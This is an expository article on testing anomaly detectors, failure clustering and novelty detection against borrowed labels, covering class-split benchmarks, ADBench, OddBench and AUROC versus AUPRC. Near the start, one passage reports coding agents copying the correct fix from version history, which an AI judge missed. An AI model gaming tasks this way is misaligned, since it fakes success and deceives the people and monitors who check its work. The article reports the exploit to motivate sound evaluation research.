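# How detectors of anomalies, failure clusters and novel behaviour are tested against labelled data

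## What these systems produce and why borrowed labels are used to test them

Anomaly detection is the automated search for cases that depart from what is normal in a given application. Banks run it on card payments, and network operators run it on their traffic. Two related tasks are failure clustering, which sorts a system's errors into groups that share a describable feature or cause, and novelty detection, which flags whatever falls outside the categories known when engineers built the detector. People use all three when they cannot list in advance what they are looking for. This also makes them hard to test, because nobody has a full set of right answers to check the results against. Researchers usually borrow labels instead. They take data that somebody has already labelled, hide the labels, run the system, and score how much of the labelling it recovers.

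The alternative to an open-ended search is to check against a list of known faults, but such lists are incomplete. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, describe coding agents that copied the correct fix from a project's version history. A language model acting as judge rated this behaviour as routine until the researchers gave it a report of the exploit.

### Scores, groups and alarms

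An anomaly detector takes a set of cases and returns a score for each one. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that deviates considerably from some concept of normality. In terms of probability, if p(x) is the density of normal cases at x, the anomalies are the points where p(x) is at or below some threshold τ. The paper gives card payments as one example. An abnormally expensive purchase lies where normal purchases are sparse, so it gets a high score and the bank sends an alert.

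Nobody knows p exactly, so a detector has to estimate it or use something simpler, such as the distance to a case's nearest neighbours. The choice matters a great deal, as Olteanu, Rossi and Yger (2022) show in *Challenges in anomaly and change point detection* with a measurement whose true value is 100. If the measurement noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a reading of 105 or more occurs less than once in three million tries. Under a Laplace distribution with the same variance, which has fatter tails, it occurs more than once in 2,500. Detectors can also output a yes or no, but Goldstein and Uchida (2016), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms for Multivariate Data*, point out that applications often rank the cases and report only the top ones.

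A failure-clustering system takes cases that have already gone wrong and groups them. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) describe a system that gives each group a name, a short description, some keywords, a list of its members and its share of all failures. They ran it on 1,500 dashcam videos of crashes and near misses and got groups such as rear-end collisions and unsafe lane changes.

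Developers of AI agents (language models that take many steps with tools to finish a task) now want the same thing. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,244 agent failures and produced 536 descriptions from them. In one example, an agent computes a total and stops before saving the report. Another agent may try to save the file and fail. The user has no report in either case, but the repairs are different, so a useful clustering separates the two failures. Simpler systems rely on the similarity of texts. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a pipeline that turns each step of an agent's run into a vector of numbers, groups nearby vectors with a standard algorithm, and has a language model name each group from a small sample. The groups a program finds may not correspond to faults. *OmicsBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on bioinformatics, set aside three clusters because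 they captured no failure.

A novelty detector compares a new case with a record of what was known before and raises an alarm when the two do not match. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) treats this as a statistical test of whether a new case comes from the same distribution as a reference dataset. A related task, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, flags inputs from outside the distribution of a model's training data. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) introduce it in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* with the example of a self-driving car that meets an object absent from its training data, issues a warning and hands control to the driver. A novelty need not be a fault. *Language Models for Novelty Detection in System Call Traces* (2023) mentions new users and rare queries on a computer system, which are novel but normal.

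### The test procedure

In a borrowed-label test, the evaluator chooses a dataset, decides which labels count as correct (the ground truth), runs the system without giving it those labels, and scores how closely its output matches them.

Gupta and colleagues did this with RoboFail, a dataset that includes 100 simulated videos of a robot failing at kitchen tasks, for which experts had defined eight failure modes. Their system received the videos, the task and the robot's plan, but not the eight modes. A language model then rated how closely each discovered group matched each expert mode. Coverage, the average of the best match for each of the eight modes, was 1.0, the maximum. The dashcam videos had no expert labels on that scale, so the researchers compared the discovered groups with a US government typology of crashes and judged the fit by eye.

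Tests that supposedly run a detector without labels often still use them to prepare the training data. Many detectors train on normal cases alone, a set-up that Goldstein and Uchida call semi-supervised, and on a labelled benchmark that means somebody used the labels to remove the anomalies from the training set. Removing them helps because, as Olteanu and colleagues explain, anomalies left in the training data bias the model of normality, so that they look more ordinary than they should. A detector in real use may have no such clean training set.

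### Where the ground truth comes from

Ground truth can come from existing classes, from cases that the evaluator plants, or from human annotation.

Reusing existing classes takes almost no extra work. An evaluator takes a classification dataset and treats some of its classes as normal and the rest as anomalous or new. *A Semi-Supervised Pipeline for Generalized Behavior Discovery from Animal-Borne Motion Time Series* (2026) reports a test of this kind, which withholds each known animal behaviour in turn and checks whether the system discovers it. This approach makes the test less realistic. Ruff and colleagues warn that the members of a borrowed class are too similar to represent real anomalies well, and that the test may leave out simple faults such as noise in an image.

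Evaluators who plant cases have full control over their number and severity. To test a detector of mislabelled records, for instance, researchers commonly change the labels on a fraction of a dataset and count how many changes the detector catches, as *Adaptive graph-based algorithms for conditional anomaly detection and semi-supervised learning* (2026) describes. Planting cases takes design work, and however much of it evaluators do, they can plant only what they can imagine and build. Olteanu and colleagues think artificial anomalies are an option in some situations but generally are not, and they cite the classic benchmarks for network intrusion.

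Ruff and colleagues call real anomalies labelled by experts the ideal case for testing detectors, but these labels are very expensive to collect because anomalies are rare. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, an expert reading payments at random would have to read about 100,000 to find 100 frauds, which would take more than 1,600 hours at a minute each. *ADBench* (2022), a large benchmark of anomaly detectors, therefore allows for applications in which experts have identified only a few anomalies. Some anomalies don't occur until the system is in use, so they can't be labelled beforehand.

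Annotators can check a system's output instead, which takes much less work. Huang and colleagues' annotators accepted 90.0% of the descriptions the system had assigned to failures and correctly rejected 83.3% of similar alternatives. This is good evidence that the descriptions fit the failures, but the check doesn't cover failures the system never collected.

### Scoring the agreement

Suppose a detector scores ten card payments, three of them fraudulent, and the bank flags every payment that scores above 0.65.

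| Payment | Score | Ground truth | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | fraud | yes |
| B | 0.90 | normal | yes |
| C | 0.80 | fraud | yes |
| D | 0.70 | normal | yes |
| E | 0.60 | normal | no |
| F | 0.50 | fraud | no |
| G | 0.40 | normal | no |
| H | 0.30 | normal | no |
| I | 0.20 | normal | no |
| J | 0.10 | normal | no |

Prevalence is the share of all cases that are truly positive, here 3 in 10. The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of frauds that the bank flags, here 2 of 3, or 67%. The false positive rate is the share of normal payments that it flags, here 2 of 7, or 29%. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, here 2 of 4, or 50%. If only one payment in a thousand were fraudulent and the true and false positive rates stayed the same, precision would drop to about 0.2%.

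Recall, precision and the false positive rate all change when the bank moves its threshold. Precision at k fixes the number of cases that somebody will review and measures the share that are true positives. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a fraud department whose analysts can handle k alerts a day. In the table, precision at 3 is 67% and precision at 5 is 40%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. The table contains 3 × 7 = 21 pairs of one fraudulent and one normal payment. Payment A outscores all seven normal payments, C outscores six and F outscores four, so the AUROC is 17/21, or about 0.81. Random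 scores give 0.5 whatever the prevalence, which makes results easy to compare across datasets and partly explains why AUROC is the most common measure in the field.

AUROC's use for rare anomalies is disputed. Ruff and colleagues warn that it can look too optimistic when one class is much larger than the other, and in that case they prefer AUPRC, the area under a curve that plots precision against recall. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) argues instead that AUROC overestimates nothing and that AUPRC is lower because it measures something else. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) also denies that AUPRC is better in every case of imbalance. The dispute matters less to a team that knows how many alerts it can read, because the team needs high precision at that number. Olteanu and colleagues similarly complain that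 researchers tend to evaluate scores rather than the decisions practitioners need.

Yang and colleagues count normal cases as positive in their survey, which can confuse readers, so their true positive rate is the share of normal cases that the detector accepts. Failure clusters have no scores to rank, so evaluators compare the discovered grouping with the labelled one. They can do this using the adjusted Rand index, which corrects for chance agreement.

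### From known categories to unknown ones

Nobody builds these systems to recover labels that already exist. A good test score is of interest because of an inference in three steps:

1. The system recovers the labelled categories.
2. So it recovers categories that nobody has labelled.
3. So it finds the ones that matter in use.

The test measures only how well a detector recovers labelled categories. Any broader conclusion about the detector needs further argument, and there is evidence that such conclusions can be wrong.

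Ruff and colleagues trained nine detectors on clean images of handwritten digits and tested them on fifteen kinds of corruption. On digits with an added stripe, all nine reached an AUROC of at least 0.999. On rescaled digits, seven fell below 0.5, meaning they tended to rank the altered images as more normal than the clean ones. Testing with only stripes as labelled anomalies would not have revealed these failures.

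Using a large collection of datasets does not solve the problem. In *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection*, Röchner, Klüttermann and colleagues (2025) wrote a trivial rule that scores a case by the fraction of its features in the top or bottom 5% of the training values. The rule ranked second of five methods on the *ADBench* datasets, with no statistically significant difference from the other four, which included recent deep-learning methods. Yet it cannot detect a lone point in the middle of a ring of normal points, because each of the point's coordinates is ordinary on its own.

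Whether a discovery is useful depends on the application. Röchner and colleagues observe that domain experts often draw the line between normal data, noise and anomalies to suit their purposes. An intensive-care monitor should miss as little as possible, whereas a fraud team that pays for every investigation needs most of its alerts to be real. A detector can correctly flag a new user as unlike all the earlier ones and still waste the time of the person who reads the alert.

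Labelled tests are still worth running because anyone can repeat them and directly compare systems on the same data and labels. Such comparisons were not always possible. Goldstein and Uchida, who complained that researchers proposing new algorithms often did not publish their datasets, ran 19 algorithms on ten datasets and released the data and code. *ADBench* later covered 30 algorithms and 57 datasets, according to *Benchmarking Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (2024). Labels also allow controlled experiments. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem*, Emmott, Das and colleagues (2015) built a large set of benchmarks that vary in how difficult, frequent and tightly clustered the anomalies are, and in how relevant the features are. Researchers can use them to see which of these conditions a given method handles.

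Labelled tests are also useful for exposing weak systems. On RoboFail, Gupta and colleagues compared their method with BERTopic, an established program for finding topics in text. BERTopic's coverage of the expert failure modes was only 0.625, and its keywords for one group began with "the", "water", "to" and "mug". If a system cannot recover failures that experts have already described, there is little reason to trust it to find new ones. Gupta and colleagues concede, however, that there is no single canonical taxonomy of failures. A low-scoring system is worth a closer look before anyone discards it, because it may have grouped the same failures in a different but equally useful way.

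## Turning classes into anomalies

Many tests of anomaly detectors are class-split benchmarks, which reuse the classes of a dataset collected for another purpose. For example, a benchmark made from images of handwritten digits might treat the digits 0 to 8 as normal and every 9 as an anomaly. A good detector should then give the 9s the highest scores.

Emmott and colleagues turned this practice into a controlled procedure. They preferred classification datasets because these are public and keep the oddities of the applications they came from. Companies and agencies often cannot publish data from real applications for privacy or security reasons, and synthetic data is simpler and tidier than any data a detector is used on in practice.

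They also had a theoretical reason for splitting data by class. The statistician D. M. Hawkins defined an outlier as an observation so far from the others that one suspects a different mechanism produced it. A detector can only look for statistical outliers, and its user hopes that these have a different origin. Testing that hope requires data in which being an outlier and having a different origin don't always coincide. Points from the far tail of a single distribution are unsuitable because they have the same origin as the rest of the data. Emmott and colleagues argue that two classes come from different generating processes, so a class-split benchmark can show how often an outlier has a different origin.

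### Building a benchmark from a mother set

The procedure starts with a source dataset, which Emmott and colleagues call a mother set. They searched the UCI repository, a public collection of machine-learning datasets, and took every classification or regression dataset with numeric values, at least 1,000 cases and no more than 200 features. This gave them 19 mother sets. They applied these criteria without regard to any detector's performance, so they could not favour a particular method.

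Next they divided each mother set into candidate normal cases and candidate anomalies. When a set had two classes, the smaller one supplied the anomalies. Five of the mother sets had a number to predict instead of a class, such as a wine's rating, so they split the cases in those sets at the median.

Ten mother sets had more than two classes. The researchers wanted to divide these classes into a normal group and an anomalous group that would be hard to tell apart. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, and recorded how often it confused each pair of classes. They then linked the classes it confused most often and put linked classes in opposite groups. If the forest confused 4 and 9 more than any other pair of digits, one would be normal and the other anomalous.

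Finally they drew cases from the two sides, one at a time, while holding four properties at chosen levels.

| Property | How Emmott and colleagues measure it | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly frequency | Share of cases that are anomalies | 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 10% |
| Point difficulty | Average estimated probability that a case belongs to the other side | Four bands, from below 1/6 to above 1/2 |
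| Clusteredness | Logarithm of the normal cases' variance divided by the anomalies' variance | Below 0 (scattered), above 0 (clustered) |
| Irrelevant features | Growth in the average distance between cases after adding noise | 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2 times |

Point difficulty is calculated from the probabilities given by a classifier that, unlike the detectors, was trained on the true labels. If even this classifier rates an anomaly as probably normal, a detector without labels has little chance of finding it.

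Clusteredness matters because many detectors flag points in sparse regions. Anomalies that resemble one another form a dense region, which a detector may classify as normal. If the normal cases have a variance of 4 and the anomalies a variance of 1, clusteredness is log(4/1), or about 1.4, which means the anomalies are more tightly packed than the normal cases.

To add an irrelevant feature, the researchers copied the values of an existing feature and assigned them to cases at random. The values look plausible but carry no information about which cases are anomalous. The average distance between cases grows roughly with the square root of the number of features, so doubling that distance in a dataset with 10 features takes about 40 features in total.

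The procedure produced 25,685 benchmarks, including comparison sets in which the researchers left one or more properties uncontrolled. Even the lowest anomaly rate, one in 1,000 cases, is high for some applications. Emmott and colleagues cite estimates for security of one anomaly in 100,000 or one in a million cases, which is 100 to 1,000 times rarer. They also capped each benchmark at 6,000 cases, so a benchmark with the lowest rate contains at most six anomalies.

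### What the controlled benchmarks revealed

Emmott and colleagues ran eight detectors on every benchmark. A detector passed if its AUROC was higher than that of 99.9% of random rankings. All eight failed on 41% of the benchmarks. That share was 28% in the easiest band of point difficulty and 75% in the hardest, and it reached 97% for benchmarks made from a mother set on yeast.

They left the failed benchmarks out of their later comparisons and advised others against using the yeast data. That is reasonable if the labels in those benchmarks mark nothing a detector could find, but the test cannot rule out that the anomalies are real and all eight methods happened to miss them.

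Among the remaining benchmarks, the choice of mother set affected the score far more than the choice of detector. A model that included the mother set, the detector and the four controlled properties explained 50% of the variation in transformed AUROC. Removing the mother set lowered this to 26%, while removing only the detector lowered it to 45%.

This means a method can come out ahead through a lucky or dishonest choice of datasets. Isolation Forest, which scores a case by how few random splits it takes to separate it from the rest, had the best average result. Emmott and colleagues then deliberately picked four mother sets on which other methods looked good. On those four, a density estimator came first by AUROC and a third detector came first by average precision, a summary of the precision-recall curve. They noted that most published results came from somewhat arbitrary lists of datasets,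 though they did not accuse anybody of cheating.

They also tried a detector that takes a line or two of code and scores each case by its distance from the average of the data. Isolation Forest's AUROC was only about 11% higher on average, and two of the eight detectors did worse than this simple detector. Some published benchmarks on which every method does well may therefore be easy enough for a method that hardly models the data.

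### ADBench becomes the standard

In 2022, *ADBench* gave researchers the common set of tests they still lacked. Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026), in *MacrOData*, called it the de facto standard for tabular data, meaning data in rows and columns. Of the 57 datasets in *ADBench*, 47 already existed, some from the work of Emmott and colleagues. *ADBench* made the other ten from collections of images and texts by class split. It took one class as normal, cut the remaining classes down to 5% of the cases, and averaged the results over every choice of normal class. Networks already trained on large collections of photographs or text converted each item into a row of numbers.

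Public datasets usually mix several kinds of anomaly, which makes it hard to see what a detector is good at. For a separate set of experiments the *ADBench* researchers therefore threw away the original anomalies, fitted a statistical model to the normal cases, and generated anomalies of four known types:

- Local anomalies come from the same clusters as the normal cases, with the spread (covariance) multiplied by five. Many of them overlap with normal data and look odd only beside their own neighbours.
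- Global anomalies can fall anywhere within limits set at 1.1 times each feature's minimum and maximum.
- Dependency anomalies have ordinary values in each feature, but the features no longer vary together. In medical records, this might be a tall adult's height next to a small child's weight.
- Clustered anomalies form groups of their own, because the researchers multiplied the average of the normal data by five.

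The study ran 98,436 experiments with 14 unsupervised detectors and 16 that use labels. No unsupervised detector was significantly better than the others when averaged over the 57 datasets, but the detectors differed clearly on the four generated types of anomaly. Local Outlier Factor (LOF), which compares how crowded the area around a case is with the areas around its neighbours, was best on local anomalies and poor on clustered ones. The k-nearest-neighbour method (kNN), which uses the distance to the k-th nearest case, was best on global anomalies.

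On the real datasets, most methods designed to learn from partial labels beat the best unsupervised detector, even when only 1% of the anomalies in the training data were labelled. (*ADBench* calls these methods semi-supervised, a term Goldstein and Uchida use only for training on normal cases alone.) But on local, global and dependency anomalies, most methods that used labels did worse than the best unsupervised one. Labelled examples of local anomalies may not help much, because these anomalies differ from one another and a few examples cannot represent them all.

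*ADBench* also copied the anomalies in each dataset until each appeared six times. The AUROC of the unsupervised detectors fell by a median of 16%, because these methods rely on anomalies being rare. The AUROC of the methods that used labels barely changed.

Some of these findings are now dated. In 2022, two unsupervised neural methods did surprisingly badly against older, simpler ones. Ding and colleagues tested 14 methods on 2,446 datasets and found that a newer kind of neural model, pretrained and then applied to each new dataset without further fitting, outperformed the rest. Neural methods that need fitting to each dataset still trailed many classical ones.

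### A trivial rule in second place

Röchner and colleagues wrote a trivial rule, which they call Quantiles, and compared it on *ADBench* with two recent neural methods, DTE and GoAD, and two established baselines, DeepSVDD (also neural) and the one-class support vector machine. All five trained on normal cases only and used standard settings. The researchers ranked them by AUROC on each dataset and averaged the ranks. Quantiles came second to DTE, and the difference between the two was not significant. This casts doubt on whether *ADBench* can distinguish a sophisticated detector from a crude one, as a standard benchmark should.

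The Quantiles rule fails badly on a ring of normal points. If these lie evenly around a circle with the anomaly at its centre, a tenth of them are extreme in the horizontal direction and another tenth in the vertical direction. Quantiles gives this fifth a score of one half and every other point, including the anomaly, a score of zero, so it never ranks the anomaly above a normal point. kNN would find the anomaly easily, because the centre is far from every other point while the points on the circle have close neighbours.

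The experiment shows that a good average rank on *ADBench* is weak evidence that a detector has learned how features combine, because a rule that uses one feature at a time can get the same rank. The five methods may still differ in quality, because a comparison of average ranks across a few dozen datasets can miss real differences, and ranks don't reflect how large the differences in performance were. The comparison also did not include kNN or Isolation Forest, and it provides little evidence about *ADBench*'s generated anomalies, where the choice of method mattered a great deal. Röchner and colleagues conclude that researchers should compare detectors within groups of similar applications.

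Ding and colleagues offer an explanation for results like this one. They found that three seemingly different methods do about equally well on *ADBench*. One is plain kNN. Another is a version of DTE, a method based on the diffusion models used to generate images. This version ranks cases in exactly the same order as their average squared distance to the nearest neighbours. The third is a network trained only on artificial data, with anomalies drawn from the same bell-shaped clusters as the normal cases but with a larger variance. All three do well if anomalies look like random noise that pushes a case away from the normal data in many features at once. Ding and colleagues infer that most anomalies in *ADBench* are of this kind.

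They infer this from which methods succeed, without having examined the anomalies individually. The inference fits the Quantiles result, because that rule picks out cases that are extreme in many features. They also complain more directly that some of the 57 datasets are near-duplicates, nearly half have fewer than 20 features, and one contains only ten anomalies. On several datasets, most methods exceed an AUROC of 0.9, and on several others they stay below 0.6, so neither group helps much in telling good detectors from bad ones.

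### When the held-out class looks normal

A class-split benchmark can also be flawed in the opposite way, by giving a sensible detector a poor score. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, including cats, dogs and ships. If cats are the anomalies and the other nine classes are normal, a photograph of a cat may closely resemble many photographs of dogs and so get a low anomaly score, below that of an ordinary ship against a strange background. If this happens often enough, the AUROC drops to 0.5 or below.

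Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Test*, propose a way to spot this problem before running any detector. Their measure, neighbourhood class leakage, works as follows. For each image, find the k most similar images in the dataset and compute the share that belong to a different class. If 7 of the 10 nearest neighbours of a cat are not cats, its leakage is 0.7. The leakage of the whole dataset is the average over its m images:

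L = (1/m) Σᵢ (number of the k nearest neighbours of image i with a different label) / k

A value near 0 means the classes form separate groups. With ten classes of equal size, neighbours picked at random would give about 0.9.

They computed leakage for Fashion-MNIST (small grey images of clothing), CIFAR-10 and Imagenette (ten classes of larger photographs). Similarity depends on how images are represented, so they used both raw pixels and the compressed codes of a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to shrink images and reconstruct them. Then they held out each class in turn as the anomaly and ran kNN, Isolation Forest and LOF. The last two columns give the share of held-out classes, averaged over the three detectors.

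| Dataset | Representation | Leakage | AUROC below 0.5 | AUROC within 0.05 of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | pixels | 0.24 | 3% | 7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | codes | 0.23 | 23% | 23% |
| CIFAR-10 | pixels | 0.76 | 43% | 13% |
| CIFAR-10 | codes | 0.79 | 50% | 3% |
| Imagenette | pixels | 0.78 | 43% | 43% |
| Imagenette | codes | 0.84 | 50% | 33% |

The clearest case is CIFAR-10 with compressed codes. Half of the results fell below 0.5 and hardly any were close to it, so the detectors were consistently wrong about some classes and consistently right about others. Reversing the scores would not help, because it would make the right results wrong, and in real use nobody knows beforehand which kind of anomaly will appear. The Imagenette results are harder to interpret because many are so close to 0.5 that some of the apparent reversals may be due to chance.

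Leakage is a useful warning sign, but there is little evidence that it predicts results. Its six values fall into two groups, one around 0.24 and the other around 0.8, so it is unclear what happens in between. Leakage had no predictive value within Fashion-MNIST, where the compressed codes had slightly lower leakage than the pixels but far more results below 0.5.

The three detectors may have failed to recognise the cats because they are old and the representations crude, and a better method might succeed. *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (2022) gives some support for this. It tests detectors on CIFAR-10 with five classes as normal and five as anomalous, in four combinations. Two earlier detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.64, while the new model scored between 0.81 and 0.93, so collapse is not unavoidable on this dataset.

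Ascárate and colleagues anticipated this reply, arguing that a method can reach a good AUROC on a labelled split by exploiting quirks of that dataset, without learning any general notion of what is unusual. How convincing this is depends on where the better methods get their advantage. In *Critical Review for One-class Classification*, Hayashi, Cimr and colleagues (2024) examined the nine best methods on the version of CIFAR-10 in which a single class is normal. All nine drew on data from outside the normal class, through either networks already trained to classify other images or outlier exposure, which means showing the detector unrelated images as examples of what is not normal.

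These methods are legitimate, since a bank or a factory can use pretrained networks too. But a network that has already learned to tell cats from dogs has an advantage when the anomalies are cats, and it may have none when the anomaly is a kind of fault that appears in no photograph collection. A high score on such a benchmark therefore partly reflects how much the earlier training overlapped with the held-out classes. The same caution applies to the image datasets in *ADBench*, whose features come from a network trained on ImageNet photographs.

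### How far the winner depends on the test

Ding and colleagues built OddBench, a collection of datasets in which somebody had recorded the anomalies as abnormal. They searched 627 million tables from the web for those in which a column had a value such as "fraud", "failure" or "defect". They checked 2,907 candidates by hand, judged 1,300 to be truly about anomalies, and kept 790 after removing duplicates. They keep the labels of 100 datasets secret for a public leaderboard, which leaves 690 for open use.

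Klüttermann, Rutinowski and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think*, used these 690 datasets to test how much a ranking of detectors depends on how researchers set up the comparison. They took seven fast algorithms and varied four choices: which datasets to include, whether to score by AUROC or AUPRC, the algorithms' settings (hyperparameters), and the random seed. Each comparison used 100 randomly chosen datasets, except when they were studying the effect of the number of datasets.

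Five of the seven algorithms came first in more than 10% of the 1,016 set-ups. For a competitive algorithm, trying at most eight random set-ups was enough to find one in which it won, so a researcher could make a new method look like the best available with little effort.

To measure the effect, Klüttermann and colleagues define rank instability as the standard deviation of each algorithm's rank across set-ups, averaged over the algorithms. It was about 0.34 ranks. This is more than a fifth of the gap between the best and worst of the seven algorithms, whose average ranks ran from 3.37 (kNN) to 4.88.

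Most of the instability came from the choice of datasets and the algorithms' settings. The choice between AUROC and AUPRC mattered less, and the random seed hardly mattered. The instability fell to roughly 0.2 with about 200 datasets, and the researchers recommend using at least that many, whereas *ADBench* has 57.

The rankings can still weed out weak methods, however, since one algorithm came first only once and another, CBLOF, never did. That conclusion needs some caution, because CBLOF was the best unsupervised detector in *ADBench*, so someone choosing a detector would get opposite advice about it from the two studies. The studies differ in more than their datasets. For example, *ADBench* leaves anomalies in the training data, whereas OddBench provides training sets of normal cases only.

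Klüttermann also co-wrote the Quantiles paper and *MacrOData*, so these criticisms of current benchmarks are not fully independent. But Emmott and colleagues found the same dependence on datasets a decade earlier, with different algorithms and data. OddBench uses recorded frauds and faults, so class splits cannot be the sole cause of unstable rankings.

### A class may not be anomalous, and an anomaly may not be a class

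There are two separate objections to class-split benchmarks, and they have opposite consequences for how to read a score.

One objection is that a class labelled anomalous may not be unusual. A horse, for example, is not odd in a collection of animal photographs. The benchmarks that Emmott and colleagues made from regression data are a more extreme case, because a wine rated just above the median can count as an anomaly while one rated just below it counts as normal. The argument that anomalies and normal points come from different processes is weak here, and the researchers rely on it only to the extent that low and high values do have different origins. Their method for dividing many classes into normal and anomalous has a similar problem, because it deliberately puts the most easily confused classes on opposite sides.

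It is reasonable for a detector to give the horse or the wine a low anomaly score, but the benchmark penalises this. Where this objection holds, a poor benchmark result may therefore be undeserved. To address this, evaluators can measure leakage or check whether a classifier trained on the labels can separate the two sides, but neither check establishes that a user would want to hear about the held-out class.

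The other objection is that anomalies may not form a class. Emmott and colleagues themselves point out that attackers keep changing their methods, that machines find new ways to fail, and that cancer is a range of diseases. When the 9s are held out of a digit dataset, the anomalies are thousands of versions of one digit, which is the sameness that Ruff and colleagues warn of. They include no 4 with a missing stroke, no scanner fault and no page inserted upside down. A detector could find every 9 and miss all of these, so a high score may be undeserved too. Scattering the anomalies, as Emmott and colleagues did in some of their benchmarks, only partly helps, because every anomaly still comes from a class that somebody had already named.

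OddBench deals with the first of these problems much better than with the second. A payment recorded as fraud is something a bank wants to find, but the label covers only the frauds that somebody noticed. Any others are counted as normal, so a detector is penalised for flagging them. Ding and colleagues also dropped every dataset on which a classifier trained with the labels could not reach an AUROC of 0.6. This sensibly excludes tables whose features carry no information about the anomaly, but it also excludes real anomalies that are hard to detect, so the collection is probably easier than the applications it represents.

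Ding and colleagues still published 856 class-split datasets alongside OddBench, in which the largest class is normal and the others make up 5% to 20% of the cases. They consider these datasets a vital stand-in for out-of-distribution detection, where the system may have to notice a class that was missing from its training data.

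## Held-out classes as a test of novelty detection

Researchers also use held-out classes to test out-of-distribution (OOD) detection in a trained classifier. If a wildlife classifier receives a photo of an animal that isn't on its list of species, every answer it can give is wrong, so its users would prefer a warning. Researchers train a classifier on the known classes, show it fresh cases from those classes and cases from the held-out ones, and measure how well a score separates the two groups. The held-out cases are new only relative to the list of known classes.

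### Scoring novelty by confidence

For each input x, a classifier computes one number per known class, z₁, z₂ and so on. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(c | x) = exp(z_c) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The standard baseline for OOD detection is the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability of whichever class comes out on top:

s(x) = max over c of p(c | x)

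The method treats a low maximum softmax probability as a sign of novelty. If a classifier trained on cats, dogs and trucks gives a photograph scores of 4, 1 and 0 for the three classes, the maximum softmax probability is 0.94 and the system accepts the photograph as known. If the scores are 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, the maximum is 0.40, not far above the minimum of one third, and the system flags the photograph as novel. The probabilities must add up to 1 even for a photograph of an aeroplane, so the method detects the aeroplane only if the classifier happens to spread its probability fairly evenly across the three classes.

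Other detectors use the classifier's features, the numbers that its last internal layer computes before it scores the classes. They flag an input whose features lie far from those of the training data. Some use nearest neighbours again, and others use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the input is from the centre of a class, adjusted for how widely the features vary in each direction. Many such detectors have been proposed, but Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that simple approaches like maximum softmax probability still tend to give state-of-the-art results.

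Studies in this area often multiply AUROC by 100, so that chance is 50. Many also report FPR95, the share of new-class cases that pass as known when the threshold lets 95% of known cases pass.

### Near novelty, distant novelty and changes of style

Near novelty (near OOD) resembles the known classes, as when a classifier trained on some dog breeds is given an image of another breed. A photograph of a frog given to a classifier of handwritten digits is an example of distant novelty (far OOD).

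A test also has to distinguish a change of meaning from a change of style. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write an image as x = f(s, c), where s is its semantic content, such as the animal in the picture, and c is everything else, such as lighting or artistic style. The label depends only on s. In a semantic shift, s falls outside the range of the training data and the right label is missing from the list of known labels. In a covariate shift, only c falls outside the training range. A cartoon cat is a covariate shift for a classifier trained on photographs, and "cat" is still the right label.

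Many benchmarks take the known classes from one dataset and the new ones from another, so the images tend to differ in style or quality as well as in class. A detector can then score well by picking up the differences in style or quality. Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models*, reduced this problem by splitting a single dataset, ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes of photographs. They used a hierarchy of word meanings to group related classes, then divided each group into known and new classes. For example, Dalmatians were known and Great Pyrenees dogs were new.

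They tested nine detectors built on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. On distant novelty, all nine had an AUROC between 90 and 95. On the new split, called ImageNet-X, they scored between 67 and 81, and adding changes of style to both sides lowered each score by another 4 to 7 points. NegLabel, the best detector on distant novelty, came eighth on ImageNet-X, so results on distant novelty are a poor guide to choosing a detector for near novelty.

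No detector scored above 57 on satellite images when half of the 62 types of building and land use were held out. This may be partly because CLIP-based models classified only about 20% to 40% of images from the known classes correctly, which left them little basis for spotting new classes.

The held-out classes in these experiments are new only in a weak sense, because CLIP was trained on a huge collection of captioned web images that probably included Great Pyrenees dogs.

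### Marginal cases

Long and colleagues argue that nobody can say exactly how different an image must be to count as new. They liken this to the sorites paradox, the problem of how many grains of sand somebody can take from a heap before it stops being a heap.

The examples come from ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection that researchers use as a source of new classes for classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K. An image labelled "African bush elephant" can count as new although the classifier knows "African elephant". So can a picture of corn, because it is labelled "food", and a photograph labelled "athlete", although the athlete is wearing a T-shirt, which is a known class. The classifier gave such images high confidence, and a benchmark that relies on the labels counts this as a failure.

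Long and colleagues therefore replaced the yes-or-no label with a measure of distance. They used CLIP to turn each image into a vector and learned a transformation that puts meaning in one half of the vector and style in the other. For each half, they measured how far an image lay from its tenth-nearest neighbour in ImageNet-1K. They used these distances to sort about 11.6 million images into eight levels of semantic shift and eight of covariate shift.

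Maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 68.0 on all of ImageNet-21K and 79.5 on the subset with larger semantic shifts. A nearest-neighbour detector improved from 65.4 to 78.7, while GradNorm, which uses the network's gradients, gained only about three points. Most methods gained nearly 40 points from the lowest semantic level to the highest.

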